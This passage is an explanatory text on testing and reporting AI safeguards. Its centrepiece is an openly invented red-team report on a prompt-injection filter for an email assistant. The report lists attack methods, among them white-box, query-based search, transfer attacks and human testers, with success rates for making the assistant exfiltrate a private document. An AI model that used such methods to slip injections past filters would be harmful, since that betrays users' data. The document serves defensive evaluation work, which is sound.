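Besides testing the filter, these steps cover account controls and what happens after release, both of which Carlini and colleagues' checklist for image classifiers largely omits. But the developer both chooses the requirement and judges whether the evidence meets it, so outside review matters. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the justification with third parties and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

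NIST's taxonomy standardises the names of attacks and classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which helps testers write a threat model and notice types of attack they have left out. NIST also warns that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, but new attacks may defeat them, which supports AISI's advice to keep reassessing safeguards after release.

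### A model report

Suppose a company has built a filter called Sluice to protect an email assistant from prompt injection. Its report could begin with this summary. The filter and the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Sluice 1.3, a BERT-type detector with 150 million parameters that scores each email before the assistant reads it |
| Main result | People and a search program with decision-only access together succeeded on 46% of targets. Without the filter, the program alone succeeded on 84%. |
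| Attacker | Can email the user, knows how Sluice works and can test emails on their own account with the same assistant |
| Definition of success | The assistant sends a private document to an outside address |
| False positives at the chosen threshold | 200 of 200,000 harmless emails from the service's users (0.10%; 95% interval 0.09–0.11%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 405 of 500 with the filter, 412 of 500 without it |

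The next table would give the results for each attack.

| Attack | Limit per target | Passed the filter | Succeeded end to end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with no filter | 2,000 queries | – | 168 of 200 (84%) | 78–88% |
| Old injections (static) | 1 try | 22 of 200 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1–5% |
| White-box | 8 GPU-hours | 188 of 200 | 142 of 200 (71%) | 64–77% |
| Score access | 2,000 queries | 161 of 200 | 118 of 200 (59%) | 52–66% |
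| Decision-only search | 2,000 queries | 60 of 200 | 46 of 200 (23%) | 18–29% |
| Transfer from a public filter | 10 tries | 52 of 200 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 11–21% |
| People with decision-only access | 2 hours | 21 of 50 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 22–48% |

The company would add these notes:

- On the 50 targets that people attacked, the decision-only search succeeded on 12 and people on 17. Six of these were the same, so together they succeeded on 23 (46%; 95% interval 33–60%).
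- On two targets, people succeeded where the white-box attack had failed. The white-box figure is therefore probably too low.
- A typical successful decision-only search took 640 queries, of which the filter blocked 352. The service closes an account after 20 blocks, so the attacker would have needed about 18 accounts.
- Two testers read every reported success and a random 200 failures, and corrected the judge's mistakes before calculating the rates.
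- Nobody tested attachments, images or languages other than English.
- The company will repeat the tests whenever it retrains Sluice or changes the assistant's model, and at least every three months.
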